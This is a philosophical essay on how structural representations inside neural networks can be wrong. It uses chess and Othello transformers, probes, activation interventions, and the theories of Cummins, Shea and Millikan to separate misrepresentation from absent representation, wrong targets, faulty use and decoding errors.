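# Misrepresentation and error in structural representations inside neural networks

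## Structural representations and five explanations of a network's mistake

A structural representation is one whose structure mirrors that of the thing it represents. The usual example is a street map, whose pattern of lines matches the pattern of streets in the town. Philosophers of mind have used the idea to explain how a brain state could be about something outside the brain. Researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, where they have found internal patterns that correspond to the squares of a game board, the streets of Manhattan and the locations of cities.

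On a structural account, an error is a mismatch between the network's internal structure and whatever that structure was supposed to represent. Such a mismatch can explain a wrong output, such as an illegal chess move or an impossible turn. But there are at least four other possible explanations, and we can rarely tell which is correct from the output alone.

### Structural correspondence

Suppose a map has three dots, a, b and c, with printed lines joining a to b and b to c, but not a to c. The dots are paired with a town's station, market and bridge, respectively. If streets run directly from the station to the market and from the market to the bridge, but not from the station to the bridge, the pairing preserves the pattern of the lines and is therefore a structural correspondence.

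The dots are the vehicles, the physical items that do the representing. Let f be the mapping that assigns each vehicle to an item in the world, let R be a relation among vehicles ("a printed line joins them") and let S be a relation among items ("a street joins them"). There is a structural correspondence when, for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂,

if R(v₁, v₂), then S(f(v₁), f(v₂)).

Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, starts from this condition and then gives a stricter, two-way one, replacing "if" with "if and only if". The one-way condition rules out a map with an invented street, but not a map that leaves out half the streets, since every line on that map still matches a street. The two-way condition rules out both kinds of error.

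R and S need not be the same kind of relation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells in the rat's brain. Each cell fires most when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite each other, so co-activation among cells corresponds to nearness among places, although the cells need not be next to each other in the brain.

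Correspondences are easy to construct. Given as many coins as there are intersections, anyone can pair each coin with an intersection and define a relation among the coins that matches how the streets connect the intersections. Theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning it must use it in a way that explains its success at a task. In Artiga's example, a traveller going from Paris to Berlin exploits a map of Europe by working out the connections and distances between cities from those between dots on the map.

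### Activations, probes and interventions

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or the names of chess squares, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers then refine (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Within each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens.

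Training sets the network's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers that a particular input produces inside the network, and patterns of activation are the vehicles here. The residual stream is the list of activations that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. If an early layer computes the positions of the pieces, a later layer receives that information through the stream. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so distances and directions between such points can serve as the relation R.

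A probe is a small model that a researcher fits to predict some property from a network's activations. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games. He fitted a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe multiplies the 512 activations by a table of weights and converts the result into probabilities for the 13 possible contents of a square (empty, or one of six types of piece in either colour). On games not used to fit them, the best probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. Probes on a network of the same shape with random weights managed about 75%, presumably because so many squares are empty or still hold their starting piece. Only the difference between the two figures is therefore evidence that the trained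 network learned to represent the board.

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and a network can carry information that it never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers intervene by editing the activations while leaving the input alone, then check whether the output changes as the supposed content predicts. Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted from the residual stream the direction that the probe had linked to that piece on that square. He then sampled new moves. In the larger network, 92% of them were legal on a board without the piece, against 40.5% when he made no edit. The network clearly played as if the piece had gone, although the edit also blurred its record of other pawns.

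### One illegal bishop move

Suppose a network writes each move as a start square followed by an end square, like the chess models trained in Balogh and Jelasity's *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). Early in the game, White's bishop moves from f1 to c4 (f1c4). Later, White pushes a pawn from g2 to g3 (g2g3). On White's next turn, the network outputs f1g2, which is illegal because f1 is empty. The error follows a pattern in human games, where the pawn move very often prepares the bishop's move from f1 to g2, so f1g2 commonly follows g2g3.

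Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) point out in *World Modeling in Transformers*. The move f1g2 therefore doesn't establish that the network has lost track of its bishop. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary written by language models, found that open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares, and took this to indicate weak internal representations of the board. That may be so, but the errors could have another cause.

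The network may keep a record of the board state and choose its moves from that record, but the record may wrongly place the bishop on f1. This is misrepresentation, because the vehicle's content does not fit its target, the current position. The probe for f1 should then return "white bishop" in this game while being reliable in others, and changing the represented state of f1 to "empty" should make f1g2 much less likely. Millière and Buckner describe the same test for a language model that gives a singular subject a plural verb. The researcher checks whether the probe classifies the subject as plural, shifts the activations towards singular, and sees whether the verb becomes singular. They regard a positive result as defeasible evidence, and only once a theory of content has settled what the state ought to represent.

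Researchers disagree about how much weight misrepresentation should carry. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, made it one of the criteria for calling a state a representation, reasoning that if representation explains success, misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion on the grounds that neither explains anything alone. The bishop example partly supports this objection, since a wrong record of f1 produces an illegal move only if later layers use that record. Diagnosing the mistake therefore requires an intervention as well as a probe reading.

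In absent representation, the network doesn't represent the board at all. It may have learned only which strings tend to follow which, so that it predicts f1g2 after g2g3. If so, nothing inside the network could be wrong about the bishop. Board probes of any form, at any layer, should do little better than probes on a random network, and no edit should act like moving or removing a piece.

A more deceptive possibility is wrong-target representation, in which the network has a rich and accurate internal state that represents something other than the board. It might track how likely human players are to start their next move from each square, given the moves so far. After g2g3, that state would mark f1 as a likely starting square, which is correct about human habits. (Williams raises the same worry about language models whose internal states mirror the colours but may track the statistics of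 colour words.) A board probe could score well on ordinary games, where the habits and the board mostly agree. It should do worse on games of random legal moves, where they disagree and the network's state still follows the habits. The label a researcher chooses matters because one set of activations can carry several properties. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) fits two families of probes to the same layer of a network that plays the board game Othello, one for what is on each square and the other for whether a move is legal and which rule it breaks.

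In faulty use, unlike misrepresentation, the network correctly records that f1 is empty and the bishop is on c4, but later computation ignores the record or draws the wrong move from it. For example, g2g3 may make f1g2 more likely, and this effect may outweigh the record. Probes for both squares should give the correct answer even as the network makes the illegal move, and there is no wrong state to correct. The fault should be in later layers, and the move should disappear when an intervention suppresses whatever promotes f1g2. *LLM CHESS* (2025) offers a loose parallel. In this benchmark, language models sometimes request an illegal move even though a list of the legal ones is already in their context. The list is part of the input and not an internal state, so the parallel shows only that correct information can be available and go unused.

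Finally, the mistake may lie in the researcher's read-out. The probe returns "white bishop" for f1, but the network represents the square as empty. This decoding error explains why the researcher believed in a misrepresentation, but it cannot have caused the illegal move, which must have another cause, probably faulty use. A better probe fitted to the same activations should give the right answer, and edits along the first probe's direction should have little effect. Karvonen recounts how the first researchers to study the Othello network failed to recover its board with linear probes. Others later succeeded when they found that the network, which had represented the board all along, distinguishes "mine" from "yours" rather than black from white.

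### Why the diagnosis matters

Each explanation predicts different mistakes on positions that the researcher has not yet tried, and each calls for a different repair.

| Explanation | Where further mistakes should appear | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | In any move that depends on f1: the network also treats the square as blocked for White's other pieces | Improve the tracking of pieces, or correct the state while the network runs |
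| Absent representation | Wherever a game leaves familiar sequences of moves | Training that produces a board in the first place, or an external board |
| Wrong-target representation | In legal games that human players would not play | Training games in which habit and board come apart |
| Faulty use | In positions with the same tempting pattern, while the probes stay correct | Change the later computation, or check moves for legality before playing them |
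| Decoding error | In the probe's reports, not in the network's moves | Refit the probe and leave the network alone |

A repair aimed at the wrong cause can achieve very little. Balogh and Jelasity trained half of their 24 chess models to predict the board as well as the next move, which should help if illegal moves come from a bad internal board. The extra training had a negligible effect on how often the models made legal moves, and other tests suggested that the boards the probes recovered had little causal connection with the moves. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), training language models to write chess commentary substantially reduced mistakes about where the pieces stood. Yet one form of added supervision, based on boards drawn in text characters, made illegal sequences of moves more frequent than in the original model. Keeping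 a position up to date over several moves is evidently a separate skill from getting a single position right.

Beckmann and colleagues had more success with a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. They traced its illegal turns to a weak and noisy signal for the taxi's current intersection, and strengthening that signal substantially restored performance. The network's map of the streets was accurate throughout. A diagnosis therefore has to specify which internal representation is wrong, which in this case was the representation of the taxi's position.

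### The order of the tests

The tests run in a fixed order, because each relies on an answer from the one before.

1. Settle what the state is supposed to represent. Until then no reading counts as an error. If the board and the habits of players are both candidates, the researcher needs games in which the two disagree.
2. Check the probe. This means trying other labels, other layers and other forms of probe, with a random network for comparison, before blaming the network for a bad reading.
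3. Ask whether the network has a distorted board or none. A distorted board still changes in an orderly way as pieces move, even if it is wrong about f1. One failed probe is not enough to establish absence.
4. Intervene. If the state had the bishop on f1 and correcting it removes the illegal move, the mistake was a misrepresentation. If the state was already correct, the search moves to the later layers and to what they do with it.

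## How a structural representation can be wrong

Calling a network's internal board wrong assumes that a state can represent one thing when it ought to represent another. The simplest structural theory, on which a state represents whatever shares its structure, leaves no room for this. If the internal board has White's bishop on f1 when the bishop is actually on c4, it shares its structure with positions in which the bishop is on f1. On this theory, it represents those positions and fits them perfectly. It doesn't represent the actual position, so it can't be wrong about it.

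The same dispute has come up over scientific models. Andreas Bartels defended the view that models represent by homomorphism, a structural correspondence that may pair two vehicles with the same thing. He claimed that the view can distinguish misrepresentation from both representation and non-representation. Pero and Suárez (2016), in *Varieties of misrepresentation and homomorphism*, reply that homomorphism does not account for misrepresentation at all.

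Causal theories of representation face a similar difficulty, as *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (Cummins, 1996) explains. On a simple causal theory, a mental state means "cow" because cows cause it. If a horse also causes the state, the theory implies that the state means "cow or horse". The state then represents the horse correctly, although we would like to say that it misrepresents the horse as a cow. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. In both theories, whatever connects the state to the world also determines its content, so a new connection changes the content when it should count as a mistake.

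Researchers who label a network's activations only by what they correlate with can't tell a misrepresentation from a correct representation of something else. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for these researchers, gives the example of an activation vector for horses that a picture of a cow at night also triggers. Going by correlation alone, a researcher would conclude that the vector represents a mixture of horses and night-time cows, when it might represent only horses and sometimes activate by mistake.

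### Cummins's chess machine

Cummins proposes starting with a theory of error and using it to constrain the theory of content. His main example is a chess program in an endgame. The program has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone king, so it should win. The danger is stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. The program stores a position as a table, POS(row, column), in which each entry gives the piece on a square or is zero if the square is empty.

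1. From the current position, P1, a subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD anticipates that the opponent's king will move into the corner.
2. To prevent stalemate, it investigates a reply with the machine's own king, after which the opponent's king would step out of the corner. Call these three moves M, and the position they lead to P2.
3. To evaluate M, LOOK-AHEAD needs a table that represents P2. It builds a table that represents another position, P3. In P2 the machine's knight is on the third row and its king on the fourth, while in P3 they are the other way round.
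4. P3 is a stalemate. LOOK-AHEAD therefore reports that M leads to stalemate, and the machine rejects the king move that would have prevented one.

The table represents P3 accurately, and it would have been the right table to build if the routine had needed P3. The error is that the routine needed P2 at that point. Cummins calls P2 the table's target and P3 its content. Producing a representation is an error when its target on that occasion doesn't satisfy its content.

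The table gets its target from the mechanism that produces it. Cummins calls a mechanism an intender if its function is to represent a certain thing. A chess program, for example, might have a variable named CURRENT_POSITION. The rest of the program uses whatever table is stored there as the current position, so storing a table in the variable makes the current position that table's target. The state of the game determines which position that is, and the table's content plays no part in either step.

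This is why target and content have to vary independently. If the content of LOOK-AHEAD's table determined its target, the target would have been P3. If the target determined the content, any table built at that point would have represented P2. In either case, the table would have been correct.

The same state can be correct if it has one function and an error if it has another. Cummins imagines a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings, so the bell produces a state with the content "food". That state is correct if the mechanism's function is to represent the stimulus the dog should expect, but an error if its function is to represent the current sound. Likewise, a state that accurately tracks the habits of human chess players is an error only if its function is to represent the board.

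Error also differs from falsehood. Cummins describes a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and that the same is true of letters in pronounceable non-words. When an exam asks which statement best describes the effect, the student remembers only the first and gives it as the answer. That statement is true, but the answer is wrong because the target was the second statement. Likewise, finding that a network's state matches something real doesn't show that the state is correct, because its target may be something else.

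Cummins identifies the target with what the system is designed to find when it consults the state. He rejects defining it as whatever the system would have to represent to succeed, because systems can succeed by accident. The chess machine might avoid a bad move only because it represented the consequences wrongly. A researcher therefore cannot work backwards from the correct output to what the internal state should have been.

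### Forced and unforced errors

LOOK-AHEAD could have built the right table, since the format has a table for every arrangement of pieces. Some systems have no such option. In the chapter *More about Error*, Cummins separates the two cases by reference to a representational scheme, the stock of representations available to a system for some domain. Let G be the system's scheme for a domain T, and let t be a target in T. The system makes a forced error in representing t as r when

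1. G is its scheme for representing T,
2. it applies r, an element of G, to t, and
3. no element of G represents t.

It makes an unforced error when

1. G is its scheme for representing T,
2. it applies r, an element of G, to t, and
3. G contains an element that represents t, but r does not represent t.

Some errors are forced by the system of representation. Someone who tries to give neighbouring territories on a map different colours, using only three, will sometimes make a forced error because some maps need four. The Fahrenheit scale forces errors about ratios of temperature because its zero is arbitrary. Other errors are unforced, meaning that the right representation was available but the wrong one was used. A zoologist who takes a vole for a mouse makes an unforced error, as does a logic student who translates "I won't shoot unless he does" with the conditional the wrong way round.

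The wrong bishop record would be an unforced error, because a network that usually records f1 correctly has a state for "f1 is empty" and failed to produce it in this game. A network that records only what stands on each square could make a forced error. Castling is illegal once the king has moved, even if the king has returned to its starting square, so two games can reach identical boards with castling legal in only one of them. The network's scheme has no state that distinguishes the two games, so tracking the pieces more accurately would not help. Cummins argues that forced errors can be hard to correct because a new scheme requires a change in the system's architecture.

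He also warns against confusing what a scheme can express with a system's ability to use it. English grammar sets no limit on how many clauses a speaker can nest, but people lose track at a depth of about three. In a network, this would look like faulty use, because the record would be adequate but later layers could not fully exploit it. Behaviour alone may not show whether the scheme or its use is at fault. When young children get arithmetic word problems wrong, for example, followers of Piaget diagnose forced errors, while their opponents blame mistakes in processing.

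### Accounts on which use also fixes content

Cummins holds that the use of a representation fixes its target, while its content comes from structure alone. Other structural theorists think use also helps fix content, because structural correspondences are so easy to find. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), Nicholas Shea argued that an isomorphism (here, a one-to-one structural correspondence) can help fix content only if the system uses it, and hence only if it is usable. Artiga uses "structuralism" for the related thesis that structural representations differ in kind from mere detectors because the system exploits such a correspondence.

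Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops the idea into a condition on content. A correspondence between R, a relation among vehicles, and S, a relation among things in the world, fixes content when the system's processing responds systematically to R, S matters for the system's tasks, and the correspondence helps explain how the system performs them. Two vehicles that stand in R then represent that the corresponding things stand in S. On this account, the representation is wrong when the vehicles stand in R but the things do not stand in S.

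Shea argues that rats find short routes to food partly by exploiting the link between co-activation among place cells and nearness among places. If two cells came to activate each other although their places were far apart, the rat's map would be wrong about the distance. Co-activation would still represent nearness, because past journeys and their feedback have already settled what it represents. Shea thus uses history to help explain how error is possible, as Cummins uses the separation of target from content.

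A correspondence that a system never uses can't be wrong about anything. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. We could define a relation among the three calls that mirrors how high off the ground each predator usually lives. But the monkeys respond to each call without comparing it with the others, so the calls don't represent height, accurately or inaccurately.

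Real correspondences are rarely exact, and Shea doesn't require exactness on the occasions that fix content, so many candidate mappings remain. As a rough test, he asks which correspondence would most improve the system's performance if it held more accurately, and most harm performance if it held less accurately. He applies this test to an experiment in which people learned a set of cartoon birds with legs and necks of different lengths. Distances in the subjects' neural activity corresponded to differences between the birds. The subjects had to adjust one bird until it matched another, making as few changes as possible. A closer match between neural distance and leg length alone would have helped them somewhat, but a closer match with leg and neck length together would have helped more, so leg and neck length together are the better candidate for the content.

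A structural representation need not represent the property it matches most accurately. Shea says that if co-activation among a rat's place cells had matched differences in light intensity more closely than distances, it would still represent distances, because distances directly explain why the rat's routes are short. A state can even be wrong most of the time. A prey animal that bolts at every noise is usually wrong about there being a predator, but it has this disposition because of the rare occasions when it is right. Both cases give reason to doubt that a network represents whichever property a probe predicts best.

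Shea also separates misrepresentation from failure to perform a function. An animal may represent everything correctly and fail because something goes wrong when it acts, or it may misrepresent and succeed by luck. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* more simply treats misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction in systems whose function is to represent. The two accounts are compatible if "malfunction" refers only to the part that represents, but they conflict if it refers to the whole system's performance. In that case Shea's account fits networks better, because a network can represent the board incorrectly and still make a legal move.

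Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) start from structural resemblance, as O'Brien and Opie (2004) do, and treat it as a cause of the system's success. On their view, error is a lack of resemblance between the vehicle and what it stands for, and it should make the system more likely to fail.

### Millikan's criticism of Cummins

Ruth Millikan had already combined isomorphism with biological function in a 1984 book. In *Representations, targets and attitudes*, her review of Cummins, Millikan (2000) finds the outline of his theory close to her own and objects mainly to what he leaves out. Two structures are isomorphic only relative to a choice of parts and relations in each, and a rule for pairing those of one structure with those of the other. Cummins supplies a target but no such rule, and Millikan argues that without one, a structure in the chess machine could represent any position.

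LOOK-AHEAD's table contains the same four pieces as P2, but on different squares. A rule could pair each occupied cell of the table with the square where that piece stands in P2, and pair the empty cells with the empty squares in any order. Under this rule, the table matches P2 and LOOK-AHEAD has made no error. Isomorphism alone doesn't exclude this perverse rule, but the way the program uses the table does, because it reads the entry for row 3, column 5 as the piece on that square.

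Cummins can appeal to the system's scheme, since his definitions of forced and unforced error refer to it. Millikan grants that, given a definite scheme, one can reasonably ask whether a map is isomorphic to a city. But she takes the scheme to be the one the system is designed to use, which makes content depend on use after all. That looks like a good objection, though it seems to leave Cummins's main point intact. The program's way of reading tables can fix what every possible table represents, while the intender fixes the target on each occasion, so what a table represents can still differ from its target.

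Millikan's second complaint is that, on Cummins's theory, a map can be correct even if the system that has to use it cannot read it, perhaps because the map is upside down relative to that system. An application could then be correct even though it causes the system to break down. Millikan finds this peculiar, and holds that the producer's job is to make the kind of isomorph that the user can read.

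The disagreement over whether structure alone determines content affects how researchers diagnose errors. Suppose a chess network stores the board mirror-reversed, left to right, but its later layers read it as unreversed. They treat a bishop on c4 as if it were on f4, and the network makes an illegal move. If structure alone determines content, the stored board is accurate and the later layers misuse it. If content also depends on how later layers read the board, the stored board represents the bishop as being on f4 and is wrong. The same intervention would correct the move in either case, so experiments can't settle which description to use. The second fits better with how researchers test networks, because they assign content to a state partly from what later layers do with it.

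Millikan also criticises Cummins for looking for structure only inside single representations. Bees indicate the direction of nectar by dancing, and rotating the dance by a given angle corresponds to a shift in that direction. For Millikan, such relations among possible dances are enough to make the dances structural representations. Shea disagrees, because a bee deciding where to fly does not use those relations. He counts the dances as an organised system of signs instead. The same question arises for a network whose activations for different cities form a map when a researcher collects them from separate inputs. If the network never uses the distances between these activations, then on Shea's account the map is not a structural representation, and a misplaced city is not an error about distance.

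### Do targets presuppose intentionality?

A theory of representation should explain intentionality (the philosophers' term for aboutness) without assuming it. Cummins insists on this himself, since defining representation in terms of meaning or intention would be circular or regressive. Yet he says that a use of a representation "intends" its target, that the target is what the system "expects" to find, and that the function of LOOK-AHEAD's table is to represent P2. A critic can reply that the theory uses targets to explain error, but explains targets using the intentionality it was supposed to explain.

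Part of the reply is that these words are technical. Cummins says that the machine forms no intention, and that its "expectation" is an assumption built into its design. The word "represent" in the description of the function is a bigger problem, but the function can be described without semantic terms. If a representation is an isomorph, the function of the step is to produce something isomorphic to the position after M, under the program's rule for reading tables.

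It still contains the word "function". Millikan regards "intended" as a metaphor, and says that Cummins means to explain it with a naturalistic theory of functions such as her own, which holds that a mechanism's function is what evolution selected it for doing. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. Shea adds learning from feedback and the persistence of the organism as sources of functions. If any of these theories works, the account is not circular.

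The reply is weakest for the chess machine itself, whose functions come from a programmer who wanted the variable to hold the current position. The programmer's intentions explain why the machine has its targets, but the machine's dependence on them makes it a poor model of how intentionality could arise where there was none before.

### A network without named variables

The name of the variable CURRENT_POSITION in a chess program does not determine its target. If someone renamed it X17 throughout, the program would play exactly as before and its targets would be the same. Cummins says that programmers name variables after their targets, and the targets depend on how the rest of the program uses the variables' values. A trained chess network has no variable that a programmer named, but the layers that write a state and the layers that read it could in principle play the same roles as the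 parts of the program that set and use the variable. Interventions can also reveal the rule by which later layers read the state, which is the part Millikan found missing.

A neural network has no independent statement of what each part is for, whereas a programmer can say that LOOK-AHEAD needed P2, and anyone can check the code. Because all the layers of a transformer share one residual stream, a single activation pattern may serve several purposes, each with its own target.

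Training is the obvious substitute for the programmer in determining what a state represents. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* suggests that an activation vector represents horses if training optimised it to fire when horses are present, even if it sometimes fires at cows. A researcher would then have to study what training selected for, as well as what the finished network does. Shea's account similarly allows feedback during learning to establish functions. It implies that the random network in Karvonen's comparison cannot misrepresent the board, since no feedback has given its states a function.

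One reader's reply to the dialogue rejects the appeal to optimisation and defines error in terms of prediction. On this view, a horse vector that fires at a cow is mistaken only if it leads the system to predict wrongly, for example about what a torch would reveal. A researcher can test for such errors without reconstructing the training. But the view does not count a wrong state as an error if it happens to cause no wrong predictions, which Cummins and Shea both have reason to resist.

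Neither proposal immediately identifies a target. The dialogue illustrates the difficulty with a language model that says the earth is flat. We would call the model wrong, but it may have succeeded by its own standards if it predicted the next words well. A chess network trained only on the text of human games presents the same difficulty. Training rewarded good predictions of that text, and a record of the board and a record of players' habits would both have improved those predictions, so the reward alone doesn't determine which of the two is the target.

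## Deciding what an internal state is supposed to represent

An internal state counts as wrong only relative to what it is supposed to represent. For a network trained on sequences, such as sentences or game records, there are at least four candidates for what that is.

| Candidate target | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| The world that the sequences describe | The state has a bishop on a square that the bishop has left |
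| The statistics of the text | The state links two words that writers rarely use together |
| The set of permitted next tokens | The state allows a move that the rules forbid |
| The habits of the players in the data | The state marks a move as popular when few players choose it |

The same activation pattern can misrepresent one of these and correctly represent another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy task in which a walker starts at the first of five positions on a line. Each token is a step left, a step right or a pause, and the rules forbid only a step left from position 1 and a step right from position 5. Suppose the walker is on position 3, but the network produces the pattern it normally produces for position 4. The network has made an error if the target is the walker's position, but not if the target is the set of permitted next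 tokens, because positions 3 and 4 both permit all three.

### Matching the world by way of the text

Williams (*Mind & Language*, 2026; preprint 2025) examines this problem in text-only language models. In some of these models, the activations for colour words mirror the similarities among the colours. But people tend to use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words mirror those similarities too. A network whose activations match the word statistics will therefore also match the colours, at least roughly. The match with the colours may be a by-product of matching the word statistics, so it doesn't establish that the activations are supposed to represent the colours.

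Williams therefore applies Shea's requirement that the system exploit the match. He asks whether later processing responds to the relation among the activations, and whether the network's success depends on how closely that relation matches the world.

He finds some evidence on the first question in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who asked language models for the capitals of countries. At certain layers, the network added a vector that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the network was processing a different country, the answer often changed to that country's capital, though the edit had no effect in 37% of cases. Later processing therefore evidently responds to the vector, but the vector could correspond either to the relation between countries and their capitals or to the relation between country names and the city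 names that usually appear with them in text.

Whether a model has made an error depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard the news yet and still write "Warsaw". A language model that hasn't been retrained also answers "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital and right if its task is to predict the next word, even though its activations are the same in either case.

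Williams chooses between the tasks by looking at how the system was trained. Like Shea, he counts as success the kind of outcome that stabilised the system's behaviour in the past. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but it acquired this habit because such things were usually flies, so it fails when it catches something else. Training a model to predict text rewards the probable next word, even if the resulting sentence is false. Many language models are then fine-tuned, which means that people compare the model's answers and their ratings guide further changes to the weights. If the raters prefer true answers, this training rewards truth. On Williams's view, "Warsaw" is therefore a success for a model trained only to predict text, but it can be a failure for a fine-tuned one.

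However, the overall task doesn't fix the target of every internal state. A network trained only on text might work out a country's true capital as an intermediate step. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first find the right answer and then choose a wrong one. Another network might go straight from the country's name to the city names that usually follow it. The two could give identical answers, although only the first has a state whose target is the actual capital.

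Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish whether a network exploits the correspondence between its activations and the real relation between countries and capitals, or the correspondence between its activations and word statistics. The researcher adjusts the activations at some layer to match the real relation more closely and measures how much the network improves. Separately, the researcher adjusts the activations to match the word statistics more closely and measures the improvement again. The adjustment that helps more indicates which correspondence the network exploits. Weakening that correspondence should also reduce the network's performance more than weakening the other.

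The experiment needs cases in which the two correspondences differ. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, which writers may mention more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. Improvement should be measured by the probability the network gives to the correct next word if it was trained only to predict text, and by the truth of its answers if it was fine-tuned to answer truthfully. An edit might improve one and harm the other, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

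In the closest experiment Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues (2023) moved the activations for city names towards or away from the values that their probe associated with the correct coordinates. Moving them away made the networks much worse at naming each city's country. But these networks had learned only to predict text, and the researchers scored them on the true answers and did not adjust any rival correspondence, such as one with word statistics. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the networks use these activations, but the target could still be either a location or a pattern in text. In the abstract of the published version, Williams says that attributing real-world content requires carefully eliminating such "deflationary" alternatives.

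### Networks that group boards by their permitted moves

Vafa and colleagues tested another candidate for what the internal state represents, the set of permitted next tokens. They trained five kinds of network to predict moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over each other's discs. Different positions can permit exactly the same next moves, so a network could predict legal moves without distinguishing every position.

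Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, doesn't read a network's activations. It examines how the network generalises from a few examples.

1. Give each board a random label, 0 or 1. Any two games that reach the same board get the same label.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 labelled games.
3. Record the labels that it predicts for other games.
4. Repeat the process with 100 sets of random labels.

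A network that generalises by board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. Across the 100 repetitions, it should often give different labels to games that reach different boards. Let φ(x) be the board that game x reaches, and let m(x) be the label that the network predicts for x after fine-tuning. The two scores start from these probabilities:

- respecting the board: P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))
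- distinguishing boards: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that gave every game the same label would perfectly satisfy the requirement to treat games with the same board alike, while failing to distinguish games with different boards.

After training on Othello, the transformer gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time, but scored only 0.703 for respecting the board and 0.624 for distinguishing boards. A transformer without Othello training scored about the same on the first measure (0.708) and higher on the second (0.843). Learning to predict moves had made the network less likely to treat different boards differently.

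Vafa and colleagues then divided pairs of different boards by whether both boards in a pair allowed the same moves. The scores below are for distinguishing the two boards, so a lower score means the network treated them more alike.

| Network | Same permitted moves | Different permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
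| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five networks were more likely to treat two boards alike if the boards permitted the same moves, and the differences were statistically significant. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced frequently permitted the same moves as the true board. Many of these outputs were therefore wrong if the target was the board but correct if the target was the permitted moves.

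These results don't show that the networks represented only the permitted moves. The transformer's overall score for distinguishing boards, 0.624, is almost the same as its score on pairs of boards with different permitted moves, 0.625. Pairs with the same permitted moves must therefore have been rare, about 1% of the total or less, so they can't account for most of its failures. The researchers also drew the test positions from the first ten moves of games, so the scores may not apply to later play.

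The trained transformer had also learned something about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict which colour had more discs, which would be hard to infer from the legal next moves alone. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained transformer.

A network also has a reason to keep some information that doesn't affect the next token. In the toy task, positions 3 and 4 permit the same next tokens, but after two steps left, only a walker who started on 4 can step left again. A network that permanently merged the two positions would then get the permitted tokens wrong. An RNN has to carry the difference forward because it reads one token at a time and keeps only a running summary. A transformer can still access the earlier tokens, so its current state need not contain the difference.

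The same paper includes a case in which researchers might wrongly diagnose a misrepresentation. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. These predictions count as errors about force because the fine-tuned network's task was to predict force. But the original network's task was to predict positions, and Vafa and colleagues didn't identify any state in it whose target was force. The original network is therefore better described as lacking a representation of force than as misrepresenting it.

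As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, their method can only test targets that a researcher proposes. A low score for the board doesn't show what the network represents instead.

### Illegal moves and bad moves in expert games

In chess, an internal state could plausibly represent the players' habits rather than the rules. Training on expert games does little to make a network distinguish illegal moves from legal moves so bad that no expert plays them.

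Let g be the game so far, let q(m | g) be the proportion of times that players in the data follow g with move m, and let p(m | g) be the probability that the network gives to m. For each g, training tries to minimise

−Σ q(m | g) log p(m | g),

where the sum covers all moves, legal and illegal. This is lowest when p equals q. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, of which experts only ever play three. The other 27 have a q of zero, as does every illegal move, so training pushes all their probabilities towards zero. It makes no difference whether nobody played a move because it was illegal or because it would lose the queen.

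If the training games instead consist of random legal moves, each of the 30 legal moves has a q of 1/30 and every illegal move has a q of zero, so training rewards the model only for distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones.

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.001 to both an illegal bishop move and a legal move that loses the queen. Both probabilities are almost exactly right if the network is supposed to represent how experts play, but they fail to distinguish legal from illegal moves if it is supposed to represent the rules. For a network trained on random games, the probability of the queen move would be wrong whichever target we chose, because players in those games make that move as often as any other legal move.

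The contrast is less sharp in practice. Weaker players do make bad moves, so a collection that includes their games contains some of those moves. A network may also learn the rules from expert games because tracking the pieces helps it predict which good move comes next. But separating illegal moves from terrible ones does little to improve its predictions, so an illegal move from a network trained on expert games is only weak evidence that its internal board is wrong.

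### The teleosemantic challenge

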